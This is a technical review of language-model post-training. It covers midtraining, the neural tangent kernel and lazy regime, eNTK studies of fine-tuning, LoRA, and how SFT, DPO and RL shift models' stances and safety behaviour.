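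The text a model trained on just before SFT strongly affected its results. After SFT, the 1B model scored 6% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems if that text included no mathematics, and 21% if it consisted of 42 billion tokens of mathematics and 8 billion of general text. Without the mathematical text, RL sometimes left the model worse than SFT alone, so the same RL recipe can help or harm depending on the model it starts from.

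Accuracy on mathematics levelled off after about eight passes through the SFT examples, while accuracy on other tasks peaked at two to four passes. The more SFT passes a model had made, the less RL improved it. During RL, accuracy peaked at 8 to 16 passes, but the chance that at least one of 16 answers was right fell after four passes. Qi and colleagues conclude that RL mainly makes a model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve.

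### What midtraining does

In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) define midtraining as a period that mixes specialized data with the general text of pretraining, and continued pretraining as a complete switch to specialized data. By these definitions, Qi and colleagues' best recipe is midtraining because it kept some general text.

They pretrained models with 70 million to 1 billion weights on 128 billion tokens, introduced different specialized data partway through, and then fine-tuned each model on four datasets. The specialized data helped a lot when it matched the fine-tuning dataset. Making code 20% of the mix lowered the 1B model's loss on Python code after SFT from 2.174 to 1.888, so the model gave the correct token about a third more probability on average. Mathematics data lowered the loss on mathematics problems from 0.942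 to 0.851. Data in instruction format changed the loss by 0.002 or less on every dataset. That result counts somewhat against the idea that instruction data in midtraining prepares a model for SFT, but these are small models, and instructions made up only 5% of the mix.

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a bound on forgetting. Suppose SFT takes K updates of plain gradient descent with learning rate η. The rise in the pretraining loss is at most

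−η Σ ⟨g_P, g_T⟩ + Lη(J₀ − J*).

Here g_P and g_T are the gradients of the pretraining loss and the SFT loss at each update, and the sum runs over all K updates. Their inner product is positive when a step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. J₀ is the SFT loss at the start, J* is the lowest it could go, and L limits how quickly the gradient of the pretraining loss can change. Midtraining lowers J₀, so SFT has less left to do and the bound on forgetting falls. Lowering the bound doesn't guarantee less forgetting, but in the experiments, models that did better on the new task also tended to forget less.

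In the two smallest models, mixing specialized data with general text worked better than switching entirely to specialized data, both on the new task and in retaining performance on general text. The code comparison is confounded because the mixed data was introduced at 12.6 billion tokens and the pure code at 83 billion. But the model trained on the mixture saw only about half as much code, so the amount of code doesn't explain its advantage.

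Specialized data worked well as a large share of the mix when introduced early, but a small share worked better when it was introduced late. Liu and colleagues suggest a "plasticity window", a period when the model's internal representations can still adapt easily. However, the learning rate fell throughout their runs, so the model also made smaller updates on late data, which may explain part of the effect.

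Midtraining can change a model quickly. Ettinger and colleagues tested candidate data for Olmo 3 in short runs that mixed it equally with web text. About 240 million tokens of mathematics problems solved in Python raised the score on MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, by roughly 5 points, and a general-knowledge score fell slightly. At midtraining's batch size, that run would take about 230 updates.

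The worked reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining data includes examples of catching an error and backtracking, habits that earlier research had linked to better results in RL. If an RL-Zero model suddenly starts to backtrack, RL may only have made a midtraining habit more frequent, so researchers need to test the base model for backtracking before they credit RL with creating it.

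## What the kernel regime is and what it implies for stages

Post-training moves each weight very little, so fine-tuning might be only a small correction to a fixed model. The kernel regime, or lazy regime, is the precise version of this idea. A model in this regime behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the starting weights. Its features, the internal quantities it computes from its input, stay nearly fixed. Under ideal conditions, its training loss can't plateau and then drop. A fine-tuning run that stayed in this regime would have little room for developmental stages. In the opposite case, the rich or feature-learning regime, the features change to suit the task.

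### The linear approximation and its kernel

Let f(x;θ) be the model's output on input x with weights θ, and let θ₀ be the weights at the start of the run. In a language model, the outputs are logits, the scores that the model gives every token before it converts them to probabilities, but one number per input is enough here. When the weights move only a little,

f(x;θ) ≈ f(x;θ₀) + ∇f(x;θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

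The gradient ∇f(x;θ₀) gives the rate at which the output changes with each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, but it can be as complicated a function of x as the original model. It amounts to a linear regression whose input features are the gradients at θ₀ and whose coefficients are the changes in the weights. Training changes the coefficients but not the features.

Suppose one update trains on a single example x′. It moves the weights by −η·ℓ′·∇f(x′;θ₀), where η is the learning rate and ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on x′. Substituting this into the approximation shows that the output on any other input x changes by −η·ℓ′·Θ(x,x′), where

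Θ(x,x′) = ∇f(x;θ₀)·∇f(x′;θ₀).

The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK), Θ(x,x′), is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs at x and x′ with respect to its weights. If Θ(x,x′) is large, training on x′ changes the answer to x a lot, and if it is zero, training on x′ has no effect on the answer to x. In a real network the gradients change as the weights move, so the kernel changes too. In the kernel regime, it barely changes during training.

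Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel stays constant during training in networks with random starting weights as their layers become infinitely wide. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that the weights of such networks also follow the path of the linear approximation. They then trained networks of finite width on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 updates and found that the kernel changed less in wider networks. Language models are wide, but a pretrained model's weights are far from random, so these theorems don't establish what happens in post-training.

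### Each pattern of errors decays at its own rate

With a fixed kernel and squared loss, a simple formula describes the whole course of training. Let e be the vector of errors f(x) − y on all the training examples, and let Θ be the matrix of the kernel's values on all pairs of examples. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the errors follow de/dt = −Θe. An eigenvector of Θ is a pattern of errors that the matrix only rescales, by a factor λ. The part of e along that eigenvector therefore shrinks as exp(−λt), independently of the other parts, so patterns with a large λ disappear faster than patterns with a small λ.

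Suppose there are two such patterns of size 1, with λ = 1 and λ = 0.001. The loss is ½(e^(−2t) + e^(−0.002t)), which falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly. On a logarithmic time axis, however, the same curve looks like a staircase. The loss drops from 1 to 0.5 by t = 3, is still at 0.47 when t = 30, and then falls to 0.07 by t = 1,000. The second drop looks sudden only because the logarithmic axis compresses later times, which makes a slow exponential look fast.

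Larger models with fixed kernels also go through plateaus and sudden drops. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) cites work that found this pattern in kernel ridge regression, a standard fixed-kernel method, on high-dimensional data. The method learned simple functions first and more complex ones over increasingly separated time scales. Researchers who plot post-training on a logarithmic axis should therefore also check a suspected stage on a linear axis.

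### One model in both regimes

The two-weight model from the discussion of S-curves, f = ab with loss ½(ab − y)², can train in either regime. The gradient of f is (b, a), so its kernel is the single number a² + b². If the weights start equal, they stay equal, and the kernel is 2ab. The product p = ab then follows the same S-curve equation as before, but with a general target y: dp/dt = 2p(y − p).

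| | Start at ab = 0.0001, target 1 | Start at ab = 9, target 9.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel at the start | 0.0002 | 18 |
| Kernel at the end | 2 | 19 |
| Time to close half the gap | 4.6 | 0.038 |
| Time the linear approximation predicts | about 3,500 | 0.039 |
| Shape of the loss curve | Plateau, then a drop | Almost exactly exponential |

From the small start, the loss falls from 0.500 to 0.495 at t = 2, 0.30 at t = 4 and 0.002 at t = 6. The kernel grows ten-thousandfold, and the linear approximation fails because it holds the learning speed at its tiny initial value. From the large start, the kernel grows by about 6%, and the approximation is nearly exact.

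Bigger linear networks show the same contrast. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) describes long plateaus in deep linear networks, followed by "almost stage-like transitions" to lower error. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solves two-layer linear networks exactly across the range between the regimes, and associates the lazy end with exponential learning curves and the rich end with S-shaped ones.

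A small starting output isn't enough to produce a plateau. Suppose a = 3, b = 0 and the target is 1. The output starts at zero, lower than in the plateau case, but the kernel starts at 9 and ends at about 9.2, so the error decays almost exponentially. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) explain this with a quantity that stays constant during training, which here is a² − b². When it is large compared with the target, the kernel stays close to that value throughout training. LoRA usually starts unbalanced in this way, with one of its two factors at zero. But the two-weight result doesn't carry over to every network, because Kunin and colleagues also found that some unbalanced starts speed up feature learning in nonlinear networks.

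### Why the loss cannot stall and then speed up

The argument that connects the kernel regime to stages needs two facts. The loss must be convex in the model's outputs, meaning that it never curves downwards as they change, and the outputs must be linear in the weights. Together these make the loss L convex in the weights. Under gradient flow the weights move at velocity −∇L, so the chain rule gives

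dL/dt = −‖∇L‖².

Differentiating again, with H the matrix of second derivatives of L, gives

d²L/dt² = 2∇LᵀH∇L.

Convexity means that this second expression is never negative, so the loss falls fastest at the start and its fall never speeds up. Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani (2025) prove this in *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* and note that it matters in practice, because if the curve were not convex, someone who saw a plateau might stop a run just before a large improvement. The next-token loss is convex in the logits, so the argument covers SFT as well as squared loss.

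The fall in the loss of the model f = ab can speed up during training because the model's output isn't linear in its weights. Along the line a = b, with target 1, the loss curves downwards until ab reaches 1/3, so its fall speeds up until that point and slows down afterwards.

A plateau followed by a drop is evidence that a run has left the kernel regime, provided nothing else explains it, but a smooth curve isn't evidence that a run has stayed there. For example, a run that starts at ab = 1/3 has a loss curve that never speeds up, yet its kernel triples. Features could therefore change substantially during SFT even if the loss falls smoothly.

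### Where the argument stops

**Step size.** Barzilai and colleagues proved that the result still holds for gradient descent, which takes discrete steps as real training does, when the step size is at most 1.75/M, where M is the largest curvature of the loss. Between 1.75/M and 2/M, the loss still falls at every step, but a later step can reduce it by more than an earlier one. In their example, the loss is ½x² up to x = 1 and the straight line x − ½ beyond it. Gradient descent from x = −1.8 with a step size of 1.9 takes the loss from 1.62 to 1.12 and then to 0.04, so the second step reduces it by more than twice as much as the first.

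Each update uses a mini-batch of examples, so its gradient is only an estimate. Le (2025) proved in *Convexity of Optimization Curves* that if this estimate can be wrong by some fixed percentage, no step size, however small, guarantees a convex loss curve. For example, if the first estimate is 10% too small and the next 10% too large, the second of two tiny steps lowers the loss by about 22% more than the first, so the curve is not convex. Such errors make the curve uneven, but a long plateau would require errors that persist in one direction, which random batches are unlikely to produce.

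Learning-rate warm-up from zero always makes the loss start flat and then fall faster. When the learning rate η changes over time, the second derivative of the loss is 2η²∇LᵀH∇L − η′‖∇L‖², where η′ is the rate at which η rises. At the start of warm-up, the first term is zero and the second is negative. This effect alone could produce an S-curve in Olmo 3 7B's DPO run, which uses warm-up. Under gradient flow, plotting the loss against the running sum of the learning rates instead of the number of updates removes the effect.

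Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. When the gradients shrink, the average shrinks after them, which raises the weight's effective learning rate much as a warm-up would. Adam also uses momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward. The theorems of Barzilai and colleagues cover neither this scaling nor momentum. Le gives a cautionary example from a related method, which adds a term for the change in gradient since the last step. On the loss ½x², that method can stall completely for one update and then improve again. Le distinguishes it from ordinary momentum, so the example doesn't show that Adam does the same.

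The argument applies only to the loss that training minimizes. With a fixed kernel, the error on a held-out example is a constant plus a sum of decaying exponentials whose coefficients can have opposite signs. For example, an error of 2e^(−0.1t) − e^(−t) starts at 1, rises to about 1.5 and then falls towards zero. A sudden gain on a safety test or benchmark that the run doesn't train on is therefore compatible with the kernel regime.

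**Thresholds.** A behaviour that depends on which answer is most probable can change abruptly while the logits change smoothly. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the logit of the first minus the logit of the second is 2 − 4e^(−t), where t is training time. This gap rises smoothly from −2 towards 2, and a model that always picks the answer with the higher logit switches from the second to the first at t ≈ 0.69. Scores that require several tokens to be right at once make the change sharper, as in the exact-match example earlier.

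DPO and RL objectives needn't be convex in the logits, so the argument fails even if the model is perfectly linear. If both responses in a DPO pair were one token long, the normalizing terms would cancel, leaving a convex loss that depends on the difference between two logits. Longer responses diverge after their first few tokens, so the model normalizes the later probabilities in different contexts and the terms no longer cancel. If the model is almost certain of a token that only the rejected response contains, a small change in that token's logit barely changes its probability, so learning can start slowly and then speed up.

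In RL, if the correct answer scores 1 and any other scores 0, the average reward is p, the probability of the correct answer. The slope of p with respect to that answer's logit is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is small. An RL run can therefore plateau without learning any new features. SFT doesn't stall this way because the next-token loss on the same rare answer has a slope of nearly −1.

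### What would count as leaving the regime

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) defines training as lazy when the model stays close to its linear approximation until training stops. Every model follows this approximation at first, so a short run can be lazy simply because it ends early. The most direct test is to train the linear approximation alongside the real model and compare their outputs. In the feature-learning networks studied in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2020), training was linear up to a characteristic time, after which the kernel began to change significantly.

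Researchers can also measure the kernel directly. Kunin and colleagues use the kernel distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity between the kernel matrices at two times, treated as lists of numbers. It is close to 0 in the lazy regime. But it ignores changes in overall size, and with a single training input it is always 0. For the two-weight model, it would stay at 0 even as the kernel grew ten-thousandfold. Researchers therefore need to measure the kernel's size as well as its pattern.

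A small but nonzero change in activations doesn't prove that a model has left the kernel regime. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, explains how changes in a hidden layer scale with its width n. The vector of activations has length of order √n, and training changes it by an amount of order 1 in the laziest case and of order √n in the richest. With 4,096 units per layer, the laziest case is a change of very roughly 1 part in 64. Individual units hardly move, but their combined change doesn't disappear as the layer gets wider. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured this in wide networks and argue that a strict division between lazy training and feature learning is too simple.

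Width alone doesn't decide which regime a model is in. Chizat and colleagues showed that multiplying almost any model's output by a large enough constant makes its training lazy, provided the output starts near zero. For squared loss, they give a criterion that applies at any starting point. Training is lazy when

κ = (distance from the outputs to the targets) × (size of the second derivative of the outputs) / (size of the gradient of the outputs)²

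is much less than 1, with both derivatives taken with respect to the weights. In the two-weight model, κ is about 5,000 at the small start and 0.03 at the large one. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so a large κ doesn't rule out lazy training.

Geiger and colleagues varied the output scale over 11 orders of magnitude and found that the scale separating the two regimes shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the network's width. A wider network therefore needs a smaller output scale to learn features. Fully connected networks usually did better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, did better when they learned features.

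These scaling results describe networks with random starting weights, but κ depends only on the model's behaviour near its starting point, so it is also meaningful for a pretrained model. κ can be small because the model already nearly fits the new data, or because its outputs respond strongly to small changes in the weights. Pretraining plausibly makes both more likely. SFT on a familiar format would then be a good candidate for the kernel regime, and training towards answers very different from the base model's would be a weaker one.

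## Whether language model fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime

Researchers have tested whether real fine-tuning runs stay in the kernel regime by checking whether regression with the starting model's eNTK does as well as fine-tuning, whether the linear approximation around the starting weights gives the same outputs as the fine-tuned model, and whether the eNTK stays the same during the run. The most thorough tests used a small model and short classification tasks. The evidence from larger models is mostly that their kernels change little, which can happen for reasons unrelated to the kernel regime.

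### Fourteen classification tasks

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, ran all three tests on RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million weights, pretrained to fill in blanks in text. They rephrased 14 classification tasks as fill-in-the-blank problems. After a film review, for example, they added "It was" and a blank, and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". They trained on 16 or 64 examples per class, so each training set had between 32 and 384 examples. They repeated every test on five random samples of the data.

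For kernel regression, they computed the gradients of these scores at the starting weights and fitted a classifier using only the resulting kernel. They counted a task as solved if this classifier reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. By their count, the classifier solved 12 of the 14 tasks, although three fall short in the setting shown here, which uses 64 examples per class and plain stochastic gradient descent.

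| Task | Fine-tuning accuracy | Kernel accuracy | Kernel as a share of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 99% |
| AG News (news topic) | 86.8 | 85.6 | 99% |
| MPQA (polarity of an opinion) | 84.8 | 81.2 | 96% |
| QNLI (whether a text answers a question) | 72.8 | 67.3 | 92% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 68.7 | 60.4 | 88% |
| SNLI (the same, with other sentences) | 77.3 | 65.5 | 85% |
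| TREC (type of question) | 93.2 | 77.8 | 83% |

A good regression score shows only that the gradients at the start of training contain enough information to solve the task. Fine-tuning could still solve it in another way, so Malladi and colleagues also examined the fine-tuned models. They put the fine-tuned weights into the linear approximation and required it to give at least half the improvement that fine-tuning gave. They also required the average relative distance between the kernel's entries before and after training to be below 2. Eight tasks passed consistently.

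These thresholds are loose. An entry that triples has a relative distance of 2, so a kernel can change a lot and still count as fixed. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

Fine-tuning on MPQA, QNLI, MNLI, SNLI and TREC consistently did not show kernel behaviour, which Malladi and colleagues attribute to the prompts. The TREC prompt was only a blank and a colon, and the MNLI and SNLI prompts put the word "Maybe" between two sentences, which made the text ungrammatical. The researchers prove that, under some technical conditions, fine-tuning an infinitely wide network stays in the kernel regime if the pretrained model already solves the task. A clear prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, so the model needs to change less. When they replaced the prompt with a new output layer, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning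 grew to as much as 16 points on tasks where it had been 3.

The theory doesn't fit every result. The kernel did badly on MNLI and SNLI, even though the pretrained model was already much better than chance on them. It could solve QNLI and RTE, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, even though the pretrained model was near chance on both. Malladi and colleagues say this points to a deeper mystery.

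Malladi and colleagues also extended the theory to Adam, which the convexity results of the previous section don't cover. Early in a run, Adam with a small learning rate moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss. The corresponding kernel is the inner product of one example's gradient with the signs of the other example's gradient. This extension covers only early training, and they cite a proof that no kernel can describe Adam in general when the batch is large.

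The learning rate can also determine whether fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime. On AG News, the kernel solved the task, but the most accurate Adam run didn't behave like a kernel method. Malladi and colleagues think a very small learning rate would also have solved the task, and that the larger rate used in the most accurate run took it out of the kernel regime.

### Larger models with a nearly constant kernel

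Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tested models about 60 times larger. They wanted to use the eNTK to choose training examples, which works only if the starting kernel still describes training later. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B with LoRA on financial, medical, legal and mental-health tasks. After each of ten passes through the data, they measured the cosine similarity between the current kernel matrix and the starting one. A cosine of 1 means one matrix is a multiple of the other.

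The cosine, averaged over three runs, was above 0.99 in all but two cases. It was 0.979 in both, for Llama on the financial task after the first pass and for Qwen on the medical task after the tenth. With full fine-tuning on the financial task, the final cosine ranged from 0.985 to 0.998 across four models. The cosine also stayed above 0.99 in LoRA runs of 50 passes, except at a learning rate so high that training broke down. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly amplifies feature directions that the model already had.

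These runs may have lasted only about 40 updates, compared with about 44,000 in the SFT run of Olmo 3 7B Think. That estimate assumes ten passes over 1,000 training examples, the number used in the main experiments, and 256 examples per update, which is what the listed settings give if all four processors share the work. Llama 3 8B Instruct had also already been instruction-tuned, so its results don't cover the step that first turns a base model into an assistant.

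A model's behaviour can change a lot while its kernel direction stays constant. After three passes through 1,000 legal examples, Llama's accuracy on questions about contracts fell from 69.9% to 41.1%. In the kernel tests on the same kind of task, the cosine stayed above 0.999.

The kernel can also change in size, which the cosine doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues account for this by rescaling time. If the kernel keeps its direction, the run follows the same path as one with a fixed kernel, apart from an error term, but moves faster when the kernel is larger. If the kernel grew enough, the loss could therefore plateau and then drop while the cosine stayed at 1.

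Their bound on the error term also allows more change than a cosine of 0.99 suggests. At that value, the part of the new kernel that differs in direction from the old one can be 14% as large as the part that matches it. That is small compared with the largest eigenvalues, which belong to the error patterns that training removes first. But it could completely change the patterns with small eigenvalues, which the model learns late in a run.

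### Whether one shared direction could explain the cosine

The cosine would also be high if the gradients of all the examples shared a large component. Suppose there are 100 examples in two equal groups, and the kernel value of each example with itself is 1. A fraction s of that value comes from a part of the gradient that all examples share, and the rest comes from a part that points in opposite directions in the two groups. Two examples in the same group then have a kernel value of 1, and two in different groups have a value of 2s − 1.

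Now suppose fine-tuning replaces this grouping with an unrelated one, so that the kernel sorts texts by sentiment instead of by length. The kernel now distinguishes the examples in an entirely different way, but its cosine with the old kernel is s²/(s² + (1 − s)²).

| Shared fraction s | Cosine between the kernels |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 |
| 0.97 | 0.999 |

A smaller shared fraction s is enough to keep the cosine high if the unshared parts of the gradients don't fall into two groups. If each example's unshared part points in one of 50 directions at random, and training redraws them all at random, the cosine is still about 0.99 when s is 0.6.

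One shared direction alone could therefore produce cosines like these, and there is some evidence that language models have one. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, compared a model's final-layer vectors for different texts. Their average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. The eNTK is the sum of two parts. One is the inner product of these vectors. The other depends on how the vectors change with the weights, and Tomihari's figures don't show how much of that part is shared across texts.

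Researchers could settle this by subtracting the average gradient from each example's gradient before computing the kernel. In the two-group example, the cosine would then be 0. Wang and colleagues define their cosine on the raw kernel, so it can't distinguish a stable set of features from a stable average gradient.

Wang and colleagues' approximation of the kernel raises another doubt. To save computation, they take the gradient of the sum of all the model's outputs. If the outputs are logits, adding the same amount to each leaves every probability unchanged, so the gradient of the sum describes a change that has no effect on the loss. They report that the approximate kernel ranks pairs of examples in nearly the same order as the exact one, with a rank correlation above 0.95. That supports using the approximation to choose data, but it doesn't guarantee that the two kernels change in the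 same way during training.

### How far the linear model is from the real one

Comparing the fine-tuned model's outputs with those of its linear approximation avoids these problems. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty to fine-tuning that grows with the squared distance of the weights from their starting values. For squared loss and gradient descent, they prove that the penalty limits how far the weights can move, however long training lasts. They also bound the difference between the two models' outputs, but even with the penalty, that bound grows roughly in proportion to training time, so it guarantees little about long runs.

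They tested this with LoRA on RoBERTa-base and measured the difference at one point in training. CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Strength of the penalty | SST-2: difference in outputs | SST-2: accuracy | CoLA: difference in outputs | CoLA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.79 | 91.6 | 1.47 | 79.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 93.0 | 1.32 | 80.2 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 91.2 | 1.12 | 79.6 |
| 50 | 1.71 | 89.3 | 1.06 | 74.6 |

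Rahimi Afzal and colleagues read these results as support for their theory because a strong penalty brings the two models closer together. But on SST-2 a weak penalty moved them further apart, and the strongest penalty reduced accuracy on both tasks. Without a penalty, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions on SST-2 was 0.54. If that is an average per example in natural-log units, it is roughly the divergence between a model that gives an answer 95% probability and one that gives it 48%. By this measure, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on a simple sentiment task moved the model well away from the linear approximation.

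They also propose predicting fine-tuning results from the eNTK's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, with a small constant added to both. They computed it from 32 training examples before fine-tuning. When they trained the same set of weights on four datasets, the condition number correctly ranked the datasets by accuracy. It was 9.6 for IMDb, where accuracy reached 89.5%, and 2,320 for CoLA, where accuracy reached 73.3%. It was much less useful for comparing sets of weights within a dataset. On IMDb it ranged from 9.6 to 5,899 across sets of weights, but accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%.

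The theory doesn't explain the ranking either. The smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero, so the condition number mostly reflected the largest one. Under the theorem, a larger top eigenvalue allows a lower training loss, but in the experiments it was associated with a higher loss. The condition number may mainly measure how hard a dataset is, but four datasets are too few to tell.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers build the linear model. Malladi and colleagues put weights from ordinary fine-tuning into the linear approximation. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) describes training the linear approximation directly, to find weights that suit it, and reports better results than converting a fine-tuned model afterwards. A linear model may therefore be able to learn a task even when conversion fails. The ordinary run has still left the kernel regime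 in that case, because its weights don't work in the linear model.

### What LoRA changes

LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. One starts with random values and the other with zeros, so the product starts at zero. At the first update, only the matrix of zeros has a nonzero gradient, and that gradient is a random projection of the gradient that full fine-tuning would use. Random projections roughly preserve inner products, and Malladi and colleagues use this to prove that LoRA's kernel is close to that of full fine-tuning if the rank is high enough. At such ranks, LoRA stays in the kernel regime if full fine-tuning does.

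The condition on the rank matters because Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used rank 8 and Wang and colleagues used rank 16. Projecting onto k dimensions typically changes an inner product by about 1/√k of the product of the two gradients' lengths. For a single layer, that is about 35% at rank 8 and 25% at rank 16, although errors from different layers partly cancel. Malladi and colleagues found that LoRA and full fine-tuning performed similarly on several of their small tasks, but two methods can reach similar accuracy with different kernels.

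*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2026) calculates how the results of LoRA and full fine-tuning differ even when the linear approximation is exact. With the usual starting values, LoRA can at first change a weight matrix only along the directions that its random factor covers. For the attention matrices in RoBERTa-base, rank 8 covers 8 of the 768 input directions. For squared loss, the final outputs of the two methods differ by the part of the starting errors that full fine-tuning can remove and LoRA can't.

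LoRA leaves the kernel regime when both factors change substantially. Once the factor initialized at zero has grown, the randomly initialized factor also receives a gradient, and the set of directions LoRA can use starts to rotate. The learning rates influence how far it rotates. Zheng and Proutiere cite LoRA+, a variant whose designers argue that the two factors should have different learning rates.

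The two-weight model f = ab shows how the learning rates can decide the regime. Let a start at 3, b at 0 and the target be 1, as in the unbalanced case of the previous section. With separate learning rates η_a and η_b, the error shrinks at a speed set by η_b·a² + η_a·b². With both rates at 1, this speed rises only from 9 to 9.2, so the run is lazy. If η_a is 100 and η_b is still 1, the speed rises from 9 to 21.9 and a grows from 3 to 3.9, so the linear approximation is no longer accurate. Raising η_b instead would make the run lazier. Real LoRA factors are matrices in a nonlinear network, so this example doesn't show which rates put a language model in which regime, only that knowing a run used LoRA isn't enough to tell which regime it is in.

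### How pretraining can set the regime

The size of a model's weights before pretraining can also affect how it fine-tunes. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derived this effect exactly for diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature has its own small set of weights and its coefficient comes from products of them. Among all the solutions that fit the fine-tuning data, training finds the one with the lowest total penalty. Each feature adds a penalty for its coefficient, which depends on how strongly the network used that feature in pretraining.

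For example, suppose the weights started pretraining at a small scale, 0.01 in their measure, split equally between the two layers, and the output weights are reset to zero before fine-tuning. Their formula then gives a penalty of 0.06 for assigning a coefficient of 0.5 to a feature that had a coefficient of 1 in pretraining, and 0.74 for assigning it to a feature that pretraining didn't use. The network therefore tends to reuse its old features, even when new ones would fit the data equally well.

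Fine-tuning has four regimes, depending on the scale of the starting weights. Very large starting weights make all features about equally easy to use, so the network is lazy and pretraining has little influence. At other scales, the network can be lazy but favour its pretrained features, or it can learn a few features for the new task regardless of which ones it used before. In the fourth regime, the network both favours its pretrained features and selects among them. This helps most when the new task needs only some of the old features, and it requires smaller starting weights in the earlier layer than in the later one.

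In these networks, how the starting scale is divided between layers doesn't affect which solution pretraining finds. Two pretrained models could therefore do equally well on tests and still fine-tune in different regimes. Anguita and colleagues found that the same starting scales affected generalization in image classifiers and in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, but they didn't test language models. Their setup also resets the output weights before fine-tuning, whereas SFT, DPO and RL normally continue from the previous step's weights.

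### Instruction tuning, preference tuning and RL

The kernel regime is a reasonable approximation for short classification tasks with a clear prompt and at most a few hundred examples, at least in RoBERTa-base. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues trained the same model on a much larger set of SST-2 examples and found a wide gap between it and the linear model, so the approximation may weaken at that scale.

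It is less certain whether instruction tuning stays in the kernel regime. The results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with a model that stays in the kernel regime while it adapts to one narrow subject, but also with a model whose feature changes are hidden by a large shared direction. Training the linear approximation alongside the real model would distinguish the two. This test would be most informative on the first SFT run after pretraining, when the answer format is new to the model.

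RL has the least direct evidence. Tomihari uses the kernel at each update to calculate how training on one answer changes the probabilities of others. If the final-layer vectors all have non-negative inner products, the part of the kernel that depends on them makes a rewarded token more likely in every context. Tomihari offers this as an explanation for why RL makes answers less diverse. This calculation describes one small update, so it holds whether or not the kernel stays constant over the run.

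Tomihari also argues that RL learns effectively by reshaping the output layer early, which changes the other part of the kernel and would take the model out of the kernel regime. The evidence is that the output layer finished moving sooner than the other layers did, which shows when the layer changed but not how much the kernel changed.

None of these studies tracks the kernel through a DPO run or an RL run of a thousand updates or more, and none tests whether a linearized language model can write long answers or learn new facts.

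## What each step of the post-training pipeline changes

Most evidence about post-training as a whole comes from comparing the models that developers save at the end of each pipeline step. In most of these comparisons, SFT changes behaviour a lot and RL with verifiable rewards changes it less. DPO barely affects the model in some studies but changes it substantially in others.

### Values and safety

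In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured the stances models take on contested topics. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o then classified every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The base models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and had 3 to 8 billion weights.

SFT shifted the models toward the stances most common in its data. The WildChat dataset consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of its relevant examples are neutral. Training on it raised Llama 3 3B's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability was within the margin of error of its peak after 9% of the run. The Alpaca dataset consists of synthetic instructions, and 67% of its relevant examples are supportive. Training on it barely changed the probability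 of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models further with three preference methods: DPO, SimPO (a relative of DPO that doesn't use a frozen copy of the model) and PPO (an RL algorithm that here used a learned model of human preferences as its reward). On UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, DPO changed the probability of each stance on abortion, immigration and climate change by at most 0.13. They conclude that preference training rarely changes the values that SFT sets. However, SimPO raised the probability of support on climate change by 0.27, and PPO by 0.20. Both changes are larger than the 0.15 change that they count as an effect of SFT on Alpaca, though that was on a different topic.

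Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result with commercial models. The team took pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, ran SFT with Gemini's usual data, and compared them with the released models. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, awareness of being tested, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, cheating on a coding task, and responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The two kinds of model gave "remarkably similar" results, which surprised the team. The team warns that this may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

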